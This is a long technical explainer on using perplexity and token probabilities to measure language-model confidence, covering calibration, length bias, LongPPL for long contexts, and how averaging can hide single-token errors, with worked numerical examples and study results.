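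They also used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice tasks. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with statistics on expert solutions, 5.9 with generic loss and 5.5 with the amount of computation. But generic loss was the most accurate of the three on ARC-Easy, Social IQa and PIQA. On ARC-Easy its error was 0.1 points, against 4.9 for the statistics on expert solutions.

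## Perplexity on the model's own answer as a measure of confidence

When there is no reference answer, the perplexity of the model's answer can still help a user decide how far to trust that answer. This works best for ranking short factual answers and less well on mathematics and code.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

A model computes the probability of each token as it writes, so scoring the answer takes little extra work:

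1. Generate the answer and save the probability of each chosen token.
2. Calculate the answer's perplexity from these probabilities.
3. Rank the answers by perplexity, or accept only those below a threshold.

Suppose a model answers three questions with two tokens each. The token probabilities are 0.95 and 0.98 in the first answer, 0.6 and 0.9 in the second, and 0.3 and 0.7 in the third. The perplexities are 1.04, 1.36 and 2.18. With a threshold of 1.5, a program would accept the first two answers and send the third to a person. To choose the threshold, a developer tries the method on questions with known answers and checks how many accepted answers are right.

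The same studies also use two measures related to perplexity. One is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, uncorrected for length. The other is the average entropy over the answer's positions, which also accounts for the tokens the model didn't choose. Some papers instead report the inverse of perplexity, called length-normalized probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model produces automatically. Any other signal requires asking the model for it or interpreting the model's behaviour.

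Perplexity is attractive mainly because it takes little extra time to compute. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, timed several methods on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Perplexity added less than 0.05% to the time six models took to generate their answers. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, added 248% to 324%.

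### Why a model's own answers look certain

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, always picks the most probable token. If answers are one token long, the model's own answer is therefore at least as probable as any other, including the reference answer. If only four answers are possible, the model's own answer must have a probability of at least 0.25, so its perplexity can't exceed 4. The perplexity of a reference answer has no such limit, so it makes sense to compare the perplexities of the model's own answers with each other, but not with those of reference answers.

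With longer answers, greedy decoding usually has the same effect, but there are exceptions because it chooses each token without considering the ones that could follow. Suppose the two most probable first tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses the more probable one, but if its best continuation has a probability of only 0.5, the answer has a perplexity of 1.83. If the other token has a continuation with a probability of 1, starting with that token would give a perplexity of 1.58.

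Many systems sample instead, which means that they pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. They then sometimes write an unlikely token, so perplexity can differ between two attempts at the same question. Most also use a temperature T, which changes the probabilities before sampling:

adjusted p(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and higher ones spread the probability more evenly. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

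Temperature therefore changes which answers the model writes, and it also changes their perplexity if the software reports adjusted probabilities instead of the original ones. In the example, the perplexity of the top token is 1.43 at temperature 1, 1.10 at 0.5 and 1.91 at 2 for the same model. A perplexity threshold chosen at one temperature may be useless at another. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding as a separate source of uncertainty because different settings can produce different answers from identical token probabilities.

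The chat format also affects measured confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models assign significantly higher confidence to an answer presented as their own output than to the same answer presented as the user's. Copying a model's answer into a new prompt and scoring it there may therefore give a different figure.

### Which providers return token probabilities

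The method needs the probability of each chosen token, which programming interfaces return as a logarithm, or "logprob". Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read these values. As of late 2026, they are harder to get from the newest closed models.

In January 2026, a developer wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned logprobs when the reasoning effort was "none", a setting that makes a model answer without reasoning first. With reasoning on, requests for logprobs failed with the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept the "none" setting. Unless OpenAI has changed the rule that logprobs require this setting, these models do not return them.

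Google announced logprobs for the Gemini models on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later left them out of newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that this was intentional and applied to all the Gemini 3 models.

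Most of the evidence on own-answer perplexity therefore comes from open-weight models, many of them small, and from older closed ones.

### Why learning to predict text can produce calibrated answers

A base model is trained only to predict text, without feedback on how often its answers are right, so it is not obvious why its confidence should match its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proposed and tested an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

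They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped the ones with the same meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the 50 answers, rather than perplexity, as the measure of the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right as often as that share predicts, for example 70% of the time on questions where the share is 70%.

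Suppose a model is not calibrated, and on some set of questions its most common answer has a 70% share but is right on only 60% of them. A simple change would reduce the model's loss. Whenever the share is 70%, the model could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. This would lower the share to 60%. The correct answer would become less probable on 60% of the questions and more probable on the other 40%, and its negative log-probability would fall by an average of 0.023 per question.

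Base models are trained to reduce exactly this loss, so training should already have removed errors that are this easy to correct. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. The argument also assumes that training finds all the easy adjustments, and this assumption has only partial theoretical support.

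An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own distribution over meanings before it starts to write. Because the model chooses one token at a time, to make "Paris" less likely in every wording it has to change the probabilities of first tokens such as "Paris", "It's" and "The", and the right changes depend on which answer each one is likely to lead to. The model has to predict which answers it is likely to give, but not which one is correct. This is easy for the capital of France but hard for a long calculation, because the model usually can't predict the result until it has worked through the steps.

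Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with fewer than 1 billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated. Calibration differed little between one-word and one-sentence answers, which fits a theory about the meanings of answers rather than their wording.

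They then tested the condition on Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes. For each model, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, models whose adapters predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated. Training the adapter requires no answer key, so a developer could use it to estimate whether a base model will be calibrated on questions that nobody has answered.

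The theory doesn't cover most forms of post-training, because the proof depends on the loss used to train base models. Suppose a question has two possible answers and, given the evidence, one has a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. A model minimizes its ordinary loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for answers that people or an automatic checker approve of. A model that keeps the 0.6 and 0.4 split earns the reward 52% of the time, while one that always gives the likelier answer earns it 60% of the time. The reward therefore favors putting all the probability on the likelier answer, even though the evidence gives it only a 60% chance of being right.

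Supervised fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as base training, so the argument still applies to it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, uses a different loss. A model can stay calibrated after such training, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and found that the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

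Even for base models, the theory does not imply that perplexity is calibrated. Suppose a model writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and another city 30% of the time. Its confidence that the answer is Paris is 70%, but neither wording of that answer has a probability above 40%.

### How post-training affects calibration

The best-known evidence predates this theory. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that post-training worsened the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports and model cards for nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

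Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated the GPT-4 test on a much larger scale. They compared base and post-trained versions of open-weight models from five providers, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics set GSM8K, and the expert-level science set GPQA.

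The models had to answer with a single letter, A, B, C or D. Müller and colleagues divided each letter's probability by the total for all four and used the result as the confidence. Apart from this rescaling, the confidence in a one-token answer is the inverse of its perplexity, so the test is directly relevant to perplexity on the model's own answer.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the answers into bins by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. The ECE was much higher on the mathematics questions and GPQA than on MMLU, and in most model families it was higher after instruction tuning than before.

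Many of the instruction-tuned models gave nearly all the probability to one letter on almost every question, whether that letter was right or wrong. Mistral's models were an exception, and reasoning models varied by provider. Müller and colleagues had no access to the providers' training methods, so they could not determine what caused this extreme confidence or why Mistral's models avoided it.

A collapse of this kind can go unnoticed if a report gives only the ECE. Suppose a model has 98% confidence in every answer. On an easy test where it gets 97% right, its ECE is 0.01, which looks excellent. On a harder test where it gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.38. The confidence is useless for finding wrong answers on either test, because it is the same for every answer. Müller and colleagues therefore plot accuracy at each level of confidence alongside the ECE.

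The study argues that no later correction can repair confidence scores that are all close to 1, because the information is gone. That is true if the scores are identical, but 0.999 and 0.9999 still differ, and they might still put the answers in a useful order. The study didn't use AUROC as a criterion, so its main results don't show how much of the useful order remains.

### Agreement among sampled answers

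Most answers are longer than a single letter. In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues had instruction-tuned and reasoning models write out full solutions on seven datasets. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA. The models wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the study compared four ways of estimating confidence:

| Method | How it works | Result |
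|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for the probability that it is right | Mostly a few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true" | Often close to 1, right or wrong |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Compare each token with alternatives that agree or conflict in meaning, then multiply the token scores | Close to 0 for long answers, right or wrong |
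| Answer agreement | Count how many of the ten responses reach the same result | Well calibrated |

The third method failed partly because it multiplies token scores, which gives long answers a low score however good they are. A thousand tokens with scores of 0.99 each multiply to about 0.00004. Perplexity would avoid this problem because it takes an average. However, the test covered only four methods, all of which give a confidence between 0 and 1, and perplexity was not one of them, so the results are indirect evidence about perplexity.

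Müller and colleagues suggest that agreement did better because it compares independent attempts, while the other methods use only one. Measuring agreement takes about as much computation as generating the answer ten times. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, and it is hard to apply to open-ended questions, where someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

Agreement between sampled answers can also depend on how the question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that models may give quite different distributions of answers to paraphrases of the same question, so a model may seem more certain on one wording than on another. Sampling one answer to each of six paraphrases, instead of six answers to one wording, gave uncertainty scores that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

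### How well perplexity ranks answers

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise declines or asks for help. This requires a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, but its values don't have to be calibrated.

Perplexity can distinguish correct from incorrect answers very well on short factual questions. Cao and colleagues tested it on greedy answers from six open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using GPT-4.1 to judge correctness. They compared it with semantic entropy and with their own method, semantic token clustering, which adds the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television". The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

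| Questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Semantic token clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.856–0.888 | 0.823–0.844 | 0.876–0.902 |
| Natural Questions | 0.697–0.760 | 0.743–0.811 | 0.767–0.827 |
| WebQuestions | 0.651–0.724 | 0.701–0.728 | 0.722–0.766 |

Even among short factual questions, whether perplexity or semantic entropy measures confidence better depends on the dataset. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, perplexity did better for all six models with a tiny fraction of the computation, but on Natural Questions it did worse for all six.

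In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied how the type of question affects these scores. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has only one correct answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out so much context that the right response is to ask what the user means. They tested 16 scores on four open-weight models and GPT-4.1.

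They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves as a system rejects its most uncertain answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. Rejecting answers at random leaves accuracy among the rest at about 60%. With a perfect uncertainty score, the system would reject the 40 wrong answers first, and accuracy would rise to 100%. PRR divides the improvement from the real score by the improvement from a perfect one, measured over rejection rates from 0% to 75%. Random rejection gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

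| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

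Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with the similarity of sampled answers, did best on questions with one correct answer. Perplexity ranked twelfth of the 16 scores on those questions, though it was not far behind most of the others. On questions with several correct answers, perplexity's PRR was a third lower. The PRR of every other score fell too, by more than half for stated confidence. A developer who tests a score only on questions with one correct answer will therefore overestimate how well it works in ordinary use.

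Perplexity did much worse on mathematics and programming in the tests by Ou and colleagues, where models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. On GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.387 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.454 for Qwen3-4B, no better than guessing. For two small Llama models, it was 0.613 and 0.585. The models answered few of these problems correctly, so the estimates are imprecise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the AUROC was 0.638 for Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.552 for Qwen3-4B.

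### Ranking and calibration can come apart

Ou and colleagues also measured both ranking (AUROC, higher is better) and calibration (ECE, lower is better) on the same TriviaQA answers. The last column shows Deg, which measures how similar several sampled answers are to each other.

| Model | Perplexity, AUROC | Perplexity, ECE | Whole-answer probability, AUROC | Whole-answer probability, ECE | Deg, AUROC |
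|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.821 | 0.603 | 0.847 | 0.217 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.628 | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.290 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.606 | 0.379 | 0.597 | 0.518 | 0.836 |

For Qwen3-4B, perplexity ranked the answers well, but the confidence derived from it was off by 60 percentage points on average (its expected calibration error, or ECE). The probability of the whole answer ranked them slightly better and was off by 22 points. Perplexity was better calibrated for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen3-4B but much worse at ranking. Perplexity's ECE depends on how one converts perplexity into a number between 0 and 1.

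The results in the table also depend heavily on the model. Perplexity ranked answers better than Deg for both Qwen models and far worse for both Llama models. All four AUROC figures are below the 0.856 to 0.888 that Cao and colleagues found on TriviaQA with other models and a different setup. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence that perplexity will work for another.

If a score ranks answers well, a developer can correct its calibration. The developer collects the model's answers to questions with known solutions and checks how often the model was right at each level of perplexity. If 85% of the answers with a perplexity below 1.1 were right, the developer assigns 85% confidence to future answers in that range. The correction holds only for the same model, settings and kind of question.

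Papers sometimes conflate calibration with ranking. Cox and colleagues, for instance, use the word "calibration" for results they measured with AUROC, so the improvement they report is in ranking.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that a high AUROC may still not be enough for systems that must keep their error rate below a strict limit. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A score ranks eight of the ten wrong answers as more uncertain than every right answer, but ranks the other two as the most certain of all. Its AUROC is 0.8. If a user keeps only the 20 most certain answers, two of them are wrong, the same 10% error rate as with no filter. One has to measure the error rate among the accepted answers to know whether a threshold is safe.

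## How averaging over tokens can hide or inflate errors

Perplexity gives every token the same weight, so one wrong digit can have little effect on the score when it appears among hundreds of easy words, and one unusual but harmless word can make a good answer look doubtful. Other ways of combining the same probabilities avoid some of these errors but introduce others.

### Four ways to combine the same probabilities

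*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares two three-token answers to explain why its training reward is based on the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. One answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other has 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The model gave the first token a low probability in both. The last column of the table extends the first answer by 17 easy tokens with a probability of 0.99 each.

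| Score | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 and 17 easy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total negative log-probability | 5.07 | 3.46 | 5.24 |
| Perplexity | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The total and perplexity both use logarithms, so one unlikely token can raise them without limit. Lowering the first probability from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the perplexity by 71%. The arithmetic mean barely changes, because one token can never lower it by more than 1/N. This is useful if the token had a low probability only because a synonym was more likely, but it hides the error if the token is a wrong name.

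Perplexity also hides a doubtful token once the answer is long enough. With 17 easy tokens added, the first answer's perplexity falls to 1.3, although the doubtful token is still there. The total stays high, but an answer of 48 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each also has a high total, 5.06, and contains no doubtful token. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) warns that both scores can hide a single uncertain token, which matters most in factual answers, where a model can be rightly confident about articles and grammar but unsure about the one name the user asked for.

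Easy tokens can't dilute the minimum token probability as they do an average. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tests confidence scores on generated code, gives the intuition that one low-confidence token may be enough to make an answer unreliable. But longer answers have more chances to contain an unlikely token, and many such tokens are harmless. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that the least probable tokens in models' written reasoning included words of doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", but also openers such as "Okay" and "Alright", which the model could have swapped without changing the reasoning.

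A compromise is to average only the least probable tokens. In the same study, averaging the least probable 10% separated right from wrong solutions best, and the separation weakened steadily as the share rose above 15%. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) similarly combines the average entropy over all positions with the highest entropy at any position.

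### Why length affects the score

The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. An answer of 10 tokens at 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.35. An answer of 40 tokens at 0.95 each has a total probability of only 0.13, although the model was more certain of every token. The long answer does better on perplexity, at 1.05 compared with 1.11 for the short one.

Multiplying the probabilities of only some tokens doesn't avoid the problem. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the score from one such method depends on both the number of tokens selected and their probabilities, so it is unclear which of the two makes the score useful.

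Dividing by length removes the bias only if tokens are equally predictable throughout an answer. Later tokens are usually more predictable because the model has more context. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) grouped the tokens of reasoning responses by position and found that their average log-probability rose steadily from beginning to end. Suppose the first five tokens of any answer have a probability of 0.6 and all later ones 0.95. A 10-token answer then has a perplexity of 1.32 and a 50-token answer 1.10. The longer answer looks more certain only because its uncertain opening makes up a smaller share of it.

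Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured both biases. They had Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, summarize news articles and solve the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with 2,000 examples from each dataset. They normalized the answer lengths and uncertainty scores, then fitted a straight line to each score as a function of length. For German-to-English translations, the slope was +0.445 for the total negative log-probability, −0.076 for perplexity and −0.113 for average token entropy. Dividing by length removed most of the upward trend and left a smaller downward one.

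Some of the relationship between length and uncertainty is real. Hard mathematics problems often need long solutions, and the models' accuracy on GSM8K fell as their solutions got longer. Longer summaries were slightly better, perhaps because they covered more of the article. In translation, output length depends mostly on the length of the source sentence, so a user can infer little about quality from it.

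### Removing the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues' correction uses the fitted line. They predict the uncertainty score from the answer's length and keep only the difference:

corrected score = score − (α × length + β)

where α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. Suppose the line predicts a perplexity of 1.40 for 20-token answers and 1.20 for 60-token answers. A 20-token answer with a perplexity of 1.35 has a corrected score of −0.05, and a 60-token answer with a perplexity of 1.30 has +0.10. By raw perplexity the longer answer looks more certain, but it is less certain than is usual for its length.

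They used this version, which needs no answer key, for translation. For summaries and mathematics, they wanted to keep the part of the trend that reflects quality, so they fitted a second line that predicts quality from length and subtracted that prediction as well. An answer therefore gets a higher uncertainty score if answers of its length tend to be worse. Fitting the second line requires some examples of known quality.

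The table shows the average change in the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which has a perfect score of 1. The translation column uses COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Score | Translation | Summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total negative log-probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Average token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
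| Similarity of sampled answers | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The correction helped perplexity most on mathematics and didn't help the total there at all, probably because longer solutions were more often wrong. The total is already biased toward scoring long solutions as uncertain, which happened to be correct here, whereas perplexity scores them as more certain.

The correction has weaknesses. On translations from Finnish, the best corrected score did slightly worse than the best raw score by some measures of quality. The correction also assumes that translation quality doesn't depend on length, which is only approximately true. In Vashurin and colleagues' results, quality had a statistically significant trend with length in 45 of 72 combinations of dataset, model and quality measure. Most of these trends were slight, but removing the whole length effect from the uncertainty score may discard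 a little useful information. A straight line may also fit poorly in dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall several times.

### When the correctness labels favour short answers

Length can distort the evaluation of a score as well as the score itself. To calculate AUROC, researchers must label each answer right or wrong, and with thousands of answers they usually do this automatically. A common method is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One of its six words matches, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.29. With the usual threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong.

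The total negative log-probability also rates this answer as relatively uncertain because it is long, so it is credited with detecting an error that the model didn't make. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that such shared biases systematically distort AUROC. Labelling errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty score can pull its AUROC toward 0.5, but they don't favour one method over another. If the errors depend on something that also affects the score, some methods look better or worse than they are.

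Researchers tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets with four models, and labelled the answers for correctness in seven ways. The ranking of the methods depended on which labels were used. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer competed well with real uncertainty scores when the labels were based on word overlap or on the similarity of numerical text representations, but it ranked last when another language model judged correctness.

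They then had four people judge each of 450 answers. The language-model judges' verdicts matched the people's most closely, so the rankings based on them are probably more accurate. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in the tests by Cao and colleagues, where perplexity did well on trivia questions, so those results are less vulnerable to this problem. But a language-model judge can also be biased. If the same model supplies both the uncertainty score and the verdict, the errors in the two may be related.

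### Tokens that depend on distant text

Length corrections still treat every token in an answer alike. This is a serious weakness in long documents, because a model can predict most words from the few sentences before them. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that, among models that can read tens of thousands of tokens, perplexity was almost unrelated to scores on long-document tasks. Developers had often used low perplexity on long texts as evidence that such models made good use of those texts.

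Fang and colleagues began with LongEval, which tests whether a model can find a number in a long list of labelled lines. The expected reply restates the question and then gives the number. Any competent model can predict the restated words without finding the right line. They varied the length of the list for two models and compared perplexity with accuracy. The perplexity of the number followed accuracy closely, but that of the other words hardly did.

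In ordinary documents, nobody has marked which tokens matter. The researchers identified them by scoring every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last K tokens:

long-short difference = ln p(token | all preceding text) − ln p(token | last K tokens)

In their illustration, a text begins by introducing Sarah's dog, Buddy, and much later describes Sarah playing with Buddy. The model gives the second "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 when it has the whole text and 0.1 when the beginning is missing. The difference in log probability is ln(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08.

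A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions. The long-short difference must be above 2, which means that the distant text makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The token's log-probability given the full text must also be above −2 (a probability above 0.135), which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. On LongEval, using the first condition alone distinguished answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the second raised this to 98.2%.

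LongPPL is the perplexity of the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues calculated it for nine models on 50 US government reports. They set K to 4,096 and used a large model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to choose the key tokens. They then correlated the models' LongPPL with their scores on three sets of long-document tasks. Since low perplexity should go with high scores, the ideal correlation is −1.

| Score | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
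|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity with more weight on tokens that gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Nine models is a small sample, but the contrast is large, and it persisted when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B chose the key tokens. However, the models under test can't each choose their own key tokens, because LongPPL no longer distinguished good models from bad ones when they did.

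A training experiment supports the same explanation. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books, giving up to five times the normal weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant text. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% with ordinary training on the same books.

Scoring so few tokens can make the results unstable. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied LongPPL to 10,000 government reports and found that only 1.42% of the tokens were key tokens. The median report had 330 key tokens, but one had only six. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excluded documents with fewer than ten key tokens after finding that their results were often unstable and occasionally reached extremely large values.

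The method also has no advantage where distant text doesn't matter. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compared strategies for short written reasoning, plain perplexity reached a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL reached 0.60 and 0.62. Plain perplexity can still be useful on long texts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), three groups found that it failed to predict how well different models understood long texts, but it did track performance among variants of a single base model.

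Averages over all tokens have also misled researchers who build models that generate speech. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) proposed several alternative scores that agreed better with people's ratings of quality. Under these scores, the gap between the best model and human speech was much smaller.

### Which words account for a difference in perplexity

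Comparing perplexities can give the right answer because of the wrong tokens. For example, a model might assign lower perplexity to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one because of the full stop at the end. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a difference in perplexity comes from the words that should matter in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*

The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, called pivotal tokens. One pair is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt labels the first sentence grammatical and the second ungrammatical. Another prompt swaps the sentences, which makes both labels false. The model passes if it gives the correct prompt a lower perplexity.

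The researchers then matched the words in the two prompts and calculated the difference in perplexity (1 / probability) for each. Their main measure is the share of the total difference that comes from the pivotal tokens:

share = sum of absolute differences for pivotal tokens / sum of absolute differences for all tokens

If the differences are 30 for the pivotal words, 12 for the full stops and 18 for everything else, the share is 0.5. A second measure subtracts the median token's share from the average share of a pivotal token, and records whether the effect favours the correct prompt.

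Prins and colleagues tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks. Four of the tasks covered grammatical agreement, ambiguous sentences, nonsensical combinations such as a person "respected by some picture", and social stereotypes. In the fifth, a control, the model had to tell a string of invented words from the same string with one real word in it. Pivotal tokens mattered more than other tokens in every task but rarely explained the whole difference. By the second measure, they sometimes explained all of it on ambiguous sentences, but at most about half on grammatical agreement, nonsensical combinations and stereotypes. Full stops contributed noticeably on stereotypes.

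High accuracy did not necessarily mean that a high share of the difference came from the words being tested. For instance, models did well on grammatical agreement, although much of the difference came from other words. Prins and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such tests overstates linguistic skill, because models may get the right answer from unexpected cues.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Both prompts contain both sentences, in opposite orders, so the method compares a word's probability when its sentence comes first with its probability when the sentence follows a near-copy of itself. Repetition makes words much easier to predict, so the other words would change in probability even if the model judged grammar perfectly. The control task supports this, because only one word should have mattered there, but its share by the second measure reached at most about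 0.6.

The choice of scale also affects how much each word counts. Prins and colleagues used perplexity without logarithms to capture the spikes that very unlikely words produce. On this scale, a change in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a difference of 500, while a change from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 8.9. With logarithms, the second change would be about three times as large as the first. Without them, a few very unlikely words can dominate the total even if they have nothing to do with the task.

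### How one error can vanish from a long answer

Fang and colleagues attributed perplexity's failures on long texts to the choice of tokens and considered the logarithmic measure itself sound. Veličković and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, they prove that averaging can hide an error almost completely, but they argue that the measure is also flawed.

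The proof concerns a model whose task is to copy a string of zeros and ones:

1. Start with a string that the model copies correctly at any length, always giving the right next bit a probability clearly above one half.
2. Flip one bit of the input. In a very long string, this changes only a tiny fraction of what the model reads.
3. Pasten and colleagues had shown that, for this type of model, two inputs of equal length with the same last token produce nearly the same probabilities if they differ in a small enough fraction of positions.
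4. The model therefore still gives every bit of the old string a probability above one half. With greedy decoding it writes the old string, which is now wrong at the flipped position.
5. Score the correct copy, which contains the flipped bit. Its loss is high at that one position and almost unchanged elsewhere. The high loss has an upper limit, so its contribution to the average shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer.

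As the strings get longer, the perplexity of the one the model copies wrongly thus gets arbitrarily close to that of the one it copies correctly. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.999 to each bit it expects and 0.001 to the other. A string that it copies correctly has a perplexity of 1.001. With one bit flipped, the model's answer is wrong at every length, but the perplexity of the correct copy falls from 1.073 at 100 bits to 1.008 at 1,000 bits and 1.002 at 10,000 bits.

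The high loss at the flipped position still shows up in the total loss, which rises by 6.9 whatever the length, and in the minimum probability, which is 0.001. But detecting it this way requires the reference answer. The model gave every bit of its own answer a probability of 0.999, so no way of combining those probabilities would reveal the mistake.

Averaging causes a similar problem in training. Each example's loss determines how strongly that example changes the model. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the loss on the correctly copied string approaches zero as the string gets longer, the training signal from the wrongly copied one also approaches zero. Training on such examples would barely correct the error.

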